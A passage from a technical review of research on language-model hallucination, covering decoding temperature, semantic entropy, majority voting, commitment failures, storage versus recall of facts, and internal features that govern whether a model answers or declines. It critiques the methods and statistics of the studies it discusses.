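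*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping all 1,094 of its questions. It compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on four recent open models, with every other setting the same. Each model's share of completely answered questions changed by less than half a percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

The two results are compatible. A model could get 500 of 1,000 questions right at temperature 0, then at temperature 1 get 50 of those wrong and 50 others right. A study that included only the 500 questions answered correctly at temperature 0 would find a 10% loss, while a study that included all 1,000 would find no change. Equal totals therefore don't show that the model gave the same answers at both temperatures. Fastowski and colleagues also tested temperatures up to 2, where unlikely tokens come up far more often.

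The largest recent comparison is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), from the company Kamiwaza AI. It tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, on documents generated from a database of made-up facts. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Some questions asked about people or details that were not in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. On these questions, a temperature above 0 gave the lowest error rate in 48 of the 90 combinations, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

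The count doesn't support that conclusion. Three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of them should have come first about 67 times in 90. They came first only 48 times, which if anything favours temperature 0. The effects were also small. A model's overall accuracy rarely differed by more than three points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Temperature 0 had a clearer disadvantage in long documents, where some models repeated themselves endlessly up to 48 times as often as at temperature 1.

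Truncated sampling can matter more in a small model. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested a model with 3 billion parameters on questions about images. The model hallucinated in 34% of its answers with greedy decoding, 36% with top-p, 42% with top-k and 43% with min-p, which keeps only tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely one.

### Errors that greedy decoding leaves

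Many errors remain even when the decoder doesn't sample randomly. The image model still got a third of its answers wrong. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, one Qwen model answered only 15.8% of the questions completely at temperature 0. In Roig's tests, the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions even at its best temperature.

Lee and colleagues examined the errors their largest model made under greedy decoding and found two main types. In the first, the model swapped one name for a similar one. For example, it credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. In the second, it made up a fact, for example that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. They attribute both types to false associations between things that appear in similar contexts in the training text. They didn't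 ask the model about these facts in other ways, so it may have been able to name Sparks if asked directly.

Greedy decoding can also add errors, for example when a right answer's probability is split across several spellings. Beam search, which compares whole candidate texts, doesn't solve the problem if the most probable text is false. *Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that it may entrench the error in that case.

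### Grouping answers by meaning

Repeated sampling can also help detect errors, because answers that disagree can't all be right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, but measured disagreement as the entropy over the groups (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

Their method has three steps. First, the model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. Second, another language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Third, the probabilities in each group are added up, and the entropy is

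SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of group c. When the model's probabilities aren't available, P(c) is simply the share of the answers that fall in the group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with logarithms to base 2 the three terms are 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33, for a total of 1.30 bits. If all ten answers use different wording, an entropy that ignores meaning would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Other sets of ten answers give these results:

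| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | 0 bits | Right |
| Canberra 9, Sydney 1 | 0.47 bits | Right |
| Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | 1.30 bits | Right |
| Sydney 6, Canberra 3, Melbourne 1 | 1.30 bits | Wrong |
| Sydney 10 | 0 bits | Wrong |

The measure does not depend on which answer is true. It is useful because, across many questions, a model's answers to the same question tend to differ more often when the model is wrong.

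Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts errors on five sets of trivia, science and maths questions, using six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. To decide whether a model was right, they graded a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

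They designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random draw. In their example, a model sometimes gives the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They say the method is not suited to "consistent errors learned from the training data", systematic failures of reasoning, or falsehoods that a model learned to produce because they earned a reward.

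High semantic entropy doesn't show what caused an error either. Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge, which could explain ten different answers about an obscure protein. But the model in the sotorasib example could produce the right answer, so whether a user saw it also depended on decoding.

The grouping can go wrong too. In one case, some of a model's answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly predicted an error. Li and Du, in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the groups can depend on the order in which the method compares the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

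### Errors that return on every draw

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that arbitrary errors were a main kind of error in the models they tested. That may be less true of larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

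Semantic entropy did not help detect self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures mostly follow from how self-consistent errors are defined, because 15 matching answers have almost no semantic entropy, while some right answers vary a little. Even so, a user who repeated the question would get no warning of these errors.

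The number of errors that look self-consistent also depends on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. At temperature 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used, the odds in favor of the wrong answer rise from 9 to 1 to as much as 81 to 1, and the right answer's probability falls to 1.2%. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 21% at temperature 1 and 83% at temperature 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent might therefore not have appeared in every sample at temperature 1.

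Simhi and colleagues found the same effect in Mistral models, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of errors with low semantic entropy. They took this as evidence that such errors don't depend on the temperature, but lowering the temperature makes sampled answers more alike, so an increase would be expected either way. The low-entropy errors they found at temperature 1 are better evidence. Raising the temperature further isn't a reliable way to expose errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally produced more disagreement but did not consistently make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

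Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. One of their findings is evidence against the first explanation. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If popular misconceptions caused most of these errors, two models trained on similar text should share more of them. But the overlap may also be low because the larger model learned some of the right answers.

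Post-training can sharpen a model's probabilities, so a base model that leaned only slightly towards a wrong answer could become an assistant that always gives it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied errors that models made with certainty on questions they could answer correctly. It found that certainty was a poorer guide to accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, which fits this explanation. Running the same test on the base version of a model would help to distinguish a learned falsehood from a slight preference that post-training had strengthened.

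The low overlap between models also suggests using a second model to check the first. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot errors from a model's internal activity as it processed an answer, then combined it with a classifier that used a second model's activity. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding Llama3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

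Resampling shows that an error recurs, but not when in the reasoning it began. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in the token probabilities of a single chain of thought. They propose that reasoning fails either through committed failure, in which the model commits to a wrong path early, or through persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles on a path and signs of trouble build up until the end.

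They asked each model to reason step by step and recorded five measures of uncertainty at every token, including entropy, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. They removed any text after the final answer so that its length would not affect the result. They then calculated the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these ten numbers whether the final answer would be wrong. They repeated this for the first 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and for the full reasoning.

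The score for each classifier is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags. The score averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the model's error rate.

Thoria and colleagues expect the score in committed failure to follow an inverted U, rising as the classifier sees more of the reasoning, peaking at what they call the commitment point, and then falling as later tokens dilute the early signal. For Gemma4-31B on a set of coding problems, the score was 0.42 after 128 tokens and 0.43 after 256, then fell to 0.37 for the full reasoning. Under persistent uncertainty, the full reasoning should give the best score. For Llama3.1-8B on competition maths, the score was 0.80 after 400 tokens and 0.82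 at the end.

Thoria and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and dataset, four of which were difficulty levels within one pairing. They classed 14 as committed and nine as persistent. The best early score was higher than the full score in all 14 committed cases, but not in six of the nine persistent cases. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, and that the probability of a result at least this good by chance was about 1 in 4,000.

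### A partly circular count

The 20 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same comparison was used to sort the cases and to test them. A case counted as committed if an early score beat the full score, and the test checked whether an early score beat the full score in committed cases. All 14 committed cases therefore had to pass when Thoria and colleagues ran the test, but the calculation treats each case as a coin toss that could have gone either way.

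Three of the persistent cases failed, which was possible because the sorting also took statistical uncertainty into account. But it is hard to see how the sorting separated the two classes. Qwen3.5-2B on school maths counts as committed with an early advantage of 0.005. Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, counts as persistent although its score was 0.30 after 400 tokens and 0.27 at the end, and it isn't among the three exceptions. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

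Searching for a peak adds another bias. If six early scores and the full score were all equally informative and differed only by noise, one of the early ones would still rank highest about six times in seven. The 95% confidence intervals that Thoria and colleagues calculated included zero in at least nine of the 14 committed cases, and the average advantage over all 14 was only 0.013. The Gemma coding result is among the clearest, with an advantage of 0.056 and an interval from 0.015 to 0.105. A fairer test would be to choose the peak on half of the questions and measure the advantage on the other half.

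Even a reliable peak would be only indirect evidence of commitment. It shows how much of the text gives the best predictions of errors across many questions, not when the model settled on an answer to any one of them. On a hard question, the model may be uncertain in the first few sentences and then do mostly routine calculation. Including those later tokens in the average would weaken the signal even if the model could still have changed its answer. To show that it couldn't, an experimenter would have to interrupt or alter the reasoning at the supposed commitment point and see whether the answer changed.

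### Why a majority vote can confirm an error

The distinction matters in practice because a common way to improve reasoning is to sample several chains of thought and take the most common final answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a model reasons 15 times:

| Chance of being right on each try | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
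| 60% | 79% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 10% | about 1 in 30,000 |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one. It works well when the wrong answers vary, since a right answer that comes up 40% of the time will usually win if the wrong answers are all different. But if a model gives the same wrong answer in nine attempts out of ten, taking more samples makes that answer more certain to win, and a user who treats agreement as confidence will see 90% support for it. The vote can't correct the mistake because the samples all come from the same model and the same question, so they share whatever caused it.

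Thoria and colleagues tested this on GPQA with 15 samples per question. They expected agreement between samples to predict errors poorly in committed cases and well in persistent ones. But agreement predicted errors far better than the token measures did in all three models they tried, with scores of about 0.78 for agreement and 0.42 for the token measures. The three included Gemma4-31B, which they had classed as committed on this test. Adding the token measures to the agreement rate raised Gemma's score by 0.026 and the scores of the two persistent models by 0.035 and 0.045. Gemma gained the least, though it should have gained the most if agreement couldn't reveal committed errors. However, none of these gains was statistically clear.

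Gemma was also wrong on 43 of 198 questions when it answered once, but its majority vote was wrong on only 20 of 196. Some of the single-answer errors may have been replies with no readable answer. Still, about half of the errors in this supposed case of early commitment disappeared with more samples, so early commitment can't explain all of them. The 20 errors that remained are better candidates, but errors caused by a false belief or a stable bias would also have remained.

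## Wrong answers given when the right one had high probability

An error that survives a majority vote may come from a false belief, but the vote counts only the answers a model writes. The probabilities behind an answer also show how likely the right one was. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom and colleagues added up these probabilities and found that the right answer's first token often had a fair amount. This is weaker than their conclusion that larger models often misfire "despite knowing the answer", because a model that gives the first token a fair probability doesn't always know the rest.

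### Adding up the ways an answer can begin

The measure applies to the step at which the model starts its answer. Yeom and colleagues take every accepted wording of the right answer, usually 5 to 20 per question, and vary the capitalisation. The first tokens of all these versions form a set S, typically of 12 to 20 tokens. The measure is their total probability:

P(S) = the sum of P(v | question and text so far) over every token v in S

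In their example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Saint" | 0.244 |
| "C" | 0.131 |
| "St" | 0.115 |
| All first tokens of the right answer | 0.501 |
| "Mos" (wrong) | 0.312 |

Greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, which here is "Mos", probably the start of "Moscow". The right answer has more probability in total, but that probability is split across several first tokens. Sampling at temperature 1 would start with one of those tokens about half the time.

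*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests. If the right option is "computer", a model may give some of its probability to "PC", which isn't on the list, and a wrong option may then rank first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't happen when the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those options have 0.50 and 0.30 and everything off the list has 0.15, the second option could reach at most 0.45. In the cathedral example, "Mos" leads "Saint" by 0.068 and all other tokens together have 0.444, so splitting probability between spellings can change which answer ranks first.

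### From 16% to 47% of errors

Yeom and colleagues tested nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, along with their base versions. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, with greedy decoding. A reply counted as wrong if it did not match any accepted answer. Yeom and colleagues call a wrong reply a commitment failure if the right answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. Six of the nine post-trained models are shown here, with the last three columns as shares of each model's wrong answers:

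| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Fitting first token, wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% | 36.8% |

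Only the errors with a wrong first token resemble the cathedral example, and they make up 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token fitted the right answer but a later one did not, as when the model wrote "Adam Levine" and the answer was Adam Smith.

The rising percentages don't establish Yeom and colleagues' conclusion that larger models "misfire more often on what they know", because they are percentages of errors, and larger models make fewer errors. A better measure is the error rate on all questions where the right answer's first tokens had a probability of at least 0.2. By Yeom and colleagues' counts, this rate fell from 69% for the smallest Qwen model to 43% for the largest, and from 50% to 38% for Llama. Larger models also gave the right answer a substantial probability on many more questions.

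### Stronger rivals and split spellings

A model can get the first token wrong because the right answer's probability is spread over several spellings or because a wrong answer is more probable. To find out which matters more, Yeom and colleagues compared 128 first-token failures by Qwen3.5 9B with 840 of its right answers, using only cases where the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. The most probable token that fit the right answer averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the right answers. The main text attributes this gap to spreading and describes the two groups as having similar total probability on the right answer. But an appendix gives the totals as about 0.26 and 0.79, so the right answer had much less probability in the failures even before any spreading. Some gap was also inevitable, because a token can't have more than half the probability if another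 token is more probable.

Two ratios in the appendix separate the explanations more clearly. One is the share of the right answer's probability that sits on its leading token, which is low when spellings split it. The other divides the wrong token's probability by the right answer's total. If the result is above 1, the wrong token would have won even against all the spellings combined. The table gives the values for the cathedral example and the median over each model's first-token failures:

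| Case | Leading token's share | Wrong token ÷ right answer's total |
|---|---|---|
| St Basil's Cathedral | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Llama 1B, base | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Llama 1B, post-trained | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B, post-trained | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The second ratio had a median above 1 in all nine post-trained models, so combining spellings could not have corrected at least half of their first-token failures. Yeom and colleagues also tried a decoder that groups variants among the 50 most probable tokens before it chooses. It corrected 2.4% of first-token failures in the post-trained Llama 70B (about four of 3,000 questions) and 1.8% in the post-trained Qwen 72B (about two). In the base versions, it corrected 5.7% and 6.7%. Failures like the cathedral example do occur, but they are rare in large post-trained models.

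In most of these errors, therefore, the model gave the right answer a substantial probability but gave a wrong answer a higher one. Resampling should often expose them. If the tokens that can begin the right answer have a total probability of 0.26, there is a 95% chance that at least one of ten samples at temperature 1 will begin with one of them. A majority vote would still usually return the wrong answer.

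### Before and after post-training

Yeom and colleagues attribute confident errors of this kind to post-training. In the first-token failures of post-trained Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. In post-trained Llama models it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. In the base models it stayed between about 0.26 and 0.33 at every size.

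The Llama models provide better evidence than the Qwen models. The Qwen series consists of four Qwen3.5 models and one older Qwen2.5 model, so the last increase, from 0.44 at 9 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion, may not be due to size. The Qwen base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters are also poor comparisons. They usually opened with a line break instead of an answer, got 1% to 3% of the questions right, and produced only 9 to 34 first-token failures each. The Llama base models answered almost as many questions correctly as the post-trained ones, except at 70 billion parameters, where the base model scored 37.5% and the post-trained model scored 44.7%.

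The contrast fits the general loss of calibration after post-training, but it doesn't show that post-training caused the errors. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, as a lower temperature does, the wrong token would become more probable, but greedy decoding would pick it either way. In the two largest models, post-training gave the wrong tokens higher probability, but the number of first-token failures fell from 210 to 170 in Llama 70B and from 119 to 114 in Qwen 72B. First-token failures rose in the seven smaller models, for example from 112 to 178 in Llama 8B, so post-training may have added some errors there.

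Commitment failures as a whole are also common in large base models, and the comparison depends on where one sets the threshold:

| Minimum probability on the right answer | Llama 70B, base | Llama 70B, post-trained | Qwen 72B, base | Qwen 72B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.7% | 53.6% | 54.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 39.5% | 47.0% | 41.8% | 40.7% |
| 0.3 | 27.0% | 42.0% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
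| 0.4 | 20.2% | 37.4% | 27.4% | 35.6% |

Commitment failures make up a larger share of both base models' errors at a threshold of 0.1 than at 0.2, and a smaller share at 0.3. As Yeom and colleagues point out, the increase with model size holds at all four thresholds, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 0.2.

### What a fitting first token shows

A probability of 0.2 on the right answer is weak evidence that the model knows it. Suppose a question asks which of the four Beatles wrote a certain song, and the model has no idea. If it gives each of them 0.25 and picks a wrong one, the result counts as a commitment failure, even though the model knew only who the four candidates were.

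The error rates of Qwen3.5 9B, which can be worked out from one of Yeom and colleagues' appendix tables, suggest that many commitment failures are ordinary uncertainty:

| Probability on fitting first tokens | Questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 252 | 75% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 212 | 59% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 203 | 44% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 840 | 31% |

A model that gives the right answer a 30% chance should be wrong about 70% of the time, which is close to the error rate in the first row. The last row is harder to explain. When the model put 80% to 100% of the probability on the right answer, it should have been wrong about one time in ten, but it was wrong almost one time in three. These 262 errors make up 39% of its commitment failures.

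One explanation is that the model was starting another answer with the same first token. If a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.9 because it is about to write "Adam Levine", the measure records 0.9 for Adam Smith, even if the model would never have written "Smith". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that openings such as "Sir" and "Saint" begin many names. "The", also among the most common openings in their smaller Qwen models, is even weaker evidence of which answer the model would give.

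Another possibility is that some of the replies marked wrong were right. Of the replies that began correctly but were marked wrong, 77% and 83% in the two largest post-trained models matched an accepted answer for two tokens, with almost no uncertainty about the second. Yeom and colleagues interpret this as commitment to a wrong phrase, such as "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington. But a scorer that looks for an accepted answer inside the reply would mark that example right. A correct name in a form missing from the list of accepted answers, perhaps with an extra middle name, would produce the same pattern. Strict scoring would also help explain why the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B got only 32.8% of the questions right. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports 50.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on 13,635 questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a third set, although the mix of questions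 and the prompts may account for some of the gap.

The same study tested the effect of supplying the correct first token. Overall accuracy rose from 50.0% to 64.9%. On questions where the model's own answer began with the wrong character, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 44.7%. The first token clearly matters, but more than half of the answers in this second group were still wrong, even though the correct first token also hints at the answer.

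*On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, changed the network's internal activity instead. Its edits produced the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but a fully right answer in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Both results undermine the inference that a model knew the answer if it favoured the right first token.

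*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* gives conflicting results for replies in full sentences, where the answer comes later. According to the main text, Qwen3.5 9B assigned an average probability of 0.77 to the right answer at the answering step, even when it went on to answer wrongly. According to the appendix, this probability was close to zero throughout the wrong replies.

None of these measurements tests early commitment as defined here. When the first token of a short reply is wrong, the model has not yet written anything that could have biased it. When only the ending is wrong, an early "Adam" might have forced the model to finish with some Adam, or "Adam Levine" might already have been the most probable reply before the model wrote anything. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need the probability of each complete name before the first token and the probability of each ending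 after it.

### Certain errors on questions a model can answer

A stricter test of knowledge is whether the model gives the right answer when asked in another way. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* applied this test to small Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. The researchers first kept the questions that a model answered correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They then asked the same questions after a different introduction and kept the cases in which the greedy answer was wrong. Finally, they measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy. They set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

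By their counts, the new introduction produced errors on about 2% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model and the prompt. In 10% to 40% of those errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold. *HACK*, a later paper by Simhi and colleagues, reported a range of 9% to 43%. A missing fact can't easily explain these errors, since the model had given the right answer six times. Unlucky sampling can't explain them either, because the wrong answers came from greedy decoding.

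One of the two introductions was less neutral than the other. It describes two students, Alice and Bob, and explains that Alice is smarter, that most students get at most three of the four questions right, and that Bob only needs to pass. The model then answers as Bob, so a mistake may come from imitating a mediocre student rather than from failing to find a fact. In the other introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. This request doesn't invite errors in the same way, but the model still made some with high certainty.

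Doubtful scoring is a more serious problem, because when the scorer marks a right answer wrong, the model will usually be certain of that answer. The paper gives six examples of errors made with high certainty, all from the child setting. In one, the model first gives June Lockhart as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, then gives Molly Parker with 89% probability. Both are right, since Parker played the role in the 2018 remake. In another, the model is marked wrong for calling the number of species in an area "species richness" instead of "biodiversity", though "species richness" is the more accurate term. The researchers removed many near-matches with automatic rules, which wouldn't catch cases like these. Other examples are real mistakes, such as when a post-trained Llama model correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, then answered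 hydrogen gas with 98% probability.

The certain errors were also fairly stable. Of the TriviaQA questions that produced a certain error in the post-trained Mistral model under either introduction, 36% did so under both. Random groups of errors of the same size overlapped by 8%, and the least certain errors by 14%. This is evidence that the certain errors are not just noise, though a question with an incomplete list of accepted answers would also produce a "certain error" both times. Certainty made less difference in the base version of Mistral, where the most certain errors overlapped by 28% and the least certain by 23%.

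A model may also know each relevant fact but answer wrongly because it fails to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* asked models to choose between two scientists, then asked separately about a fact that ruled out the wrong one and a fact that fitted the right one. One Claude configuration answered both fact questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors. Its error rate on the remaining items was about 40%, so missing knowledge made errors more likely but didn't explain most of them.

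### Facts stored but not recalled

A model may have learned a fact even if it fails every ordinary question about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and drew eight answers per question from 13 models.

To test storage, they showed the model the original article up to the point where the answer appears, a median of about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were right on either task. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig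 at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as recalled only if the model passed all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Larger models mainly stored more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Recall failures became more common because there were more stored facts that the model could fail to recall.

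The two definitions make the difference between storage and recall look larger than it is, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show storage but all four to show recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the article, and that the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time and all four 66% of the time, which is close to the reported gap. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller. The article may also help a model infer a fact it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts and turned reasoning off.

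Comparisons that use the same definition on both sides are more informative. For Gemini 3 Pro, facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages were almost as likely to be in storage as those from the most-read fifth, but much harder to recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-read pages | Least-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
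| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise the answer among four options even when they could not produce it.

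These results complicate the idea of a knowledge gap, because a fact may be in the model yet have so little probability after a particular question that no decoding rule would produce it. Calderon and colleagues did not measure these probabilities, and their test groups such cases with near misses. If the right answer came up in three of eight samples, the test counts the question as failed, though the answer's first token may have had more than enough probability for the case to count as a commitment failure.

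When models trained to reason failed to recall a fact directly, reasoning recovered it 40% to 65% of the time if the fact was stored, but only 5% to 20% of the time if it wasn't. The reasoned answers were also more consistent across samples, so the gain didn't come from extra lucky guesses. An immediate answer can therefore be wrong even when the model has learned the fact, because the model didn't get to reason first. This kind of error comes from answering early, but it can happen without the model committing to a wrong answer and then arguing for it. Writing down related facts may help simply by making the text more like the context in which the model first learned the answer.

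## The choice between answering and saying "I don't know" inside the network

A model that fails to recall a fact can still say "I don't know". Whether it does so depends largely on a computation the network finishes before it writes the first word of its reply. Researchers can study this computation by measuring and changing activity inside the network, then seeing whether the model answers or declines.

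### Familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku. Its units, called "features", often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt. Because these traces describe the imitation, they checked the results by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

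One test used the name Michael Batkin, which was unfamiliar to Haiku. Outside the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features drove the apology. Features that are active in any chat with a user switch this group on, so declining appears to be Haiku's default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

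When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the familiar-name features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened similar features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The changes that worked were also large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

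Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to unknown names of all four kinds, including the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". Strengthening this feature made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions, though the effects were weaker in the larger models. Later parts of the network need to attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and strengthening the feature also reduced that attention.

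Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to decline by building on a mechanism that already existed.

Not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 153 questions about obscure facts from before its training data ended. The model failed on about two-thirds of them and never declined. It did decline 147 of the 488 questions about later events. This model seems to answer by default and to invent an answer when the fact is missing.

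### A familiar name with a missing fact

The familiar-name features only roughly indicate whether the model can produce the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their team, it declined to answer. The familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and weakening them enough made Haiku decline. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default of declining, so the model gave a plausible guess.

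In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model makes a related kind of error, in which the wrong answer comes from a real association. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city Obama is associated with but wasn't born in. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences like this one. To identify these errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers.

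Associated errors made up 16% of all wrong answers, and their share was higher for more famous subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 95% of answers were wrong, and about 1% of those errors were associated. For the most viewed subjects, 48% of answers were wrong, and nearly 30% of those errors were associated.

Associated errors are hard to detect from inside the network. Existing detection methods distinguished other wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Training the model to decline worked on 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the associated ones. Associated errors are defined as those that depend on the name as heavily as right answers do, which explains some of the difference. Even so, there may be little sign inside a model that its answer about a famous person is wrong.

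### The margin between answering and abstaining

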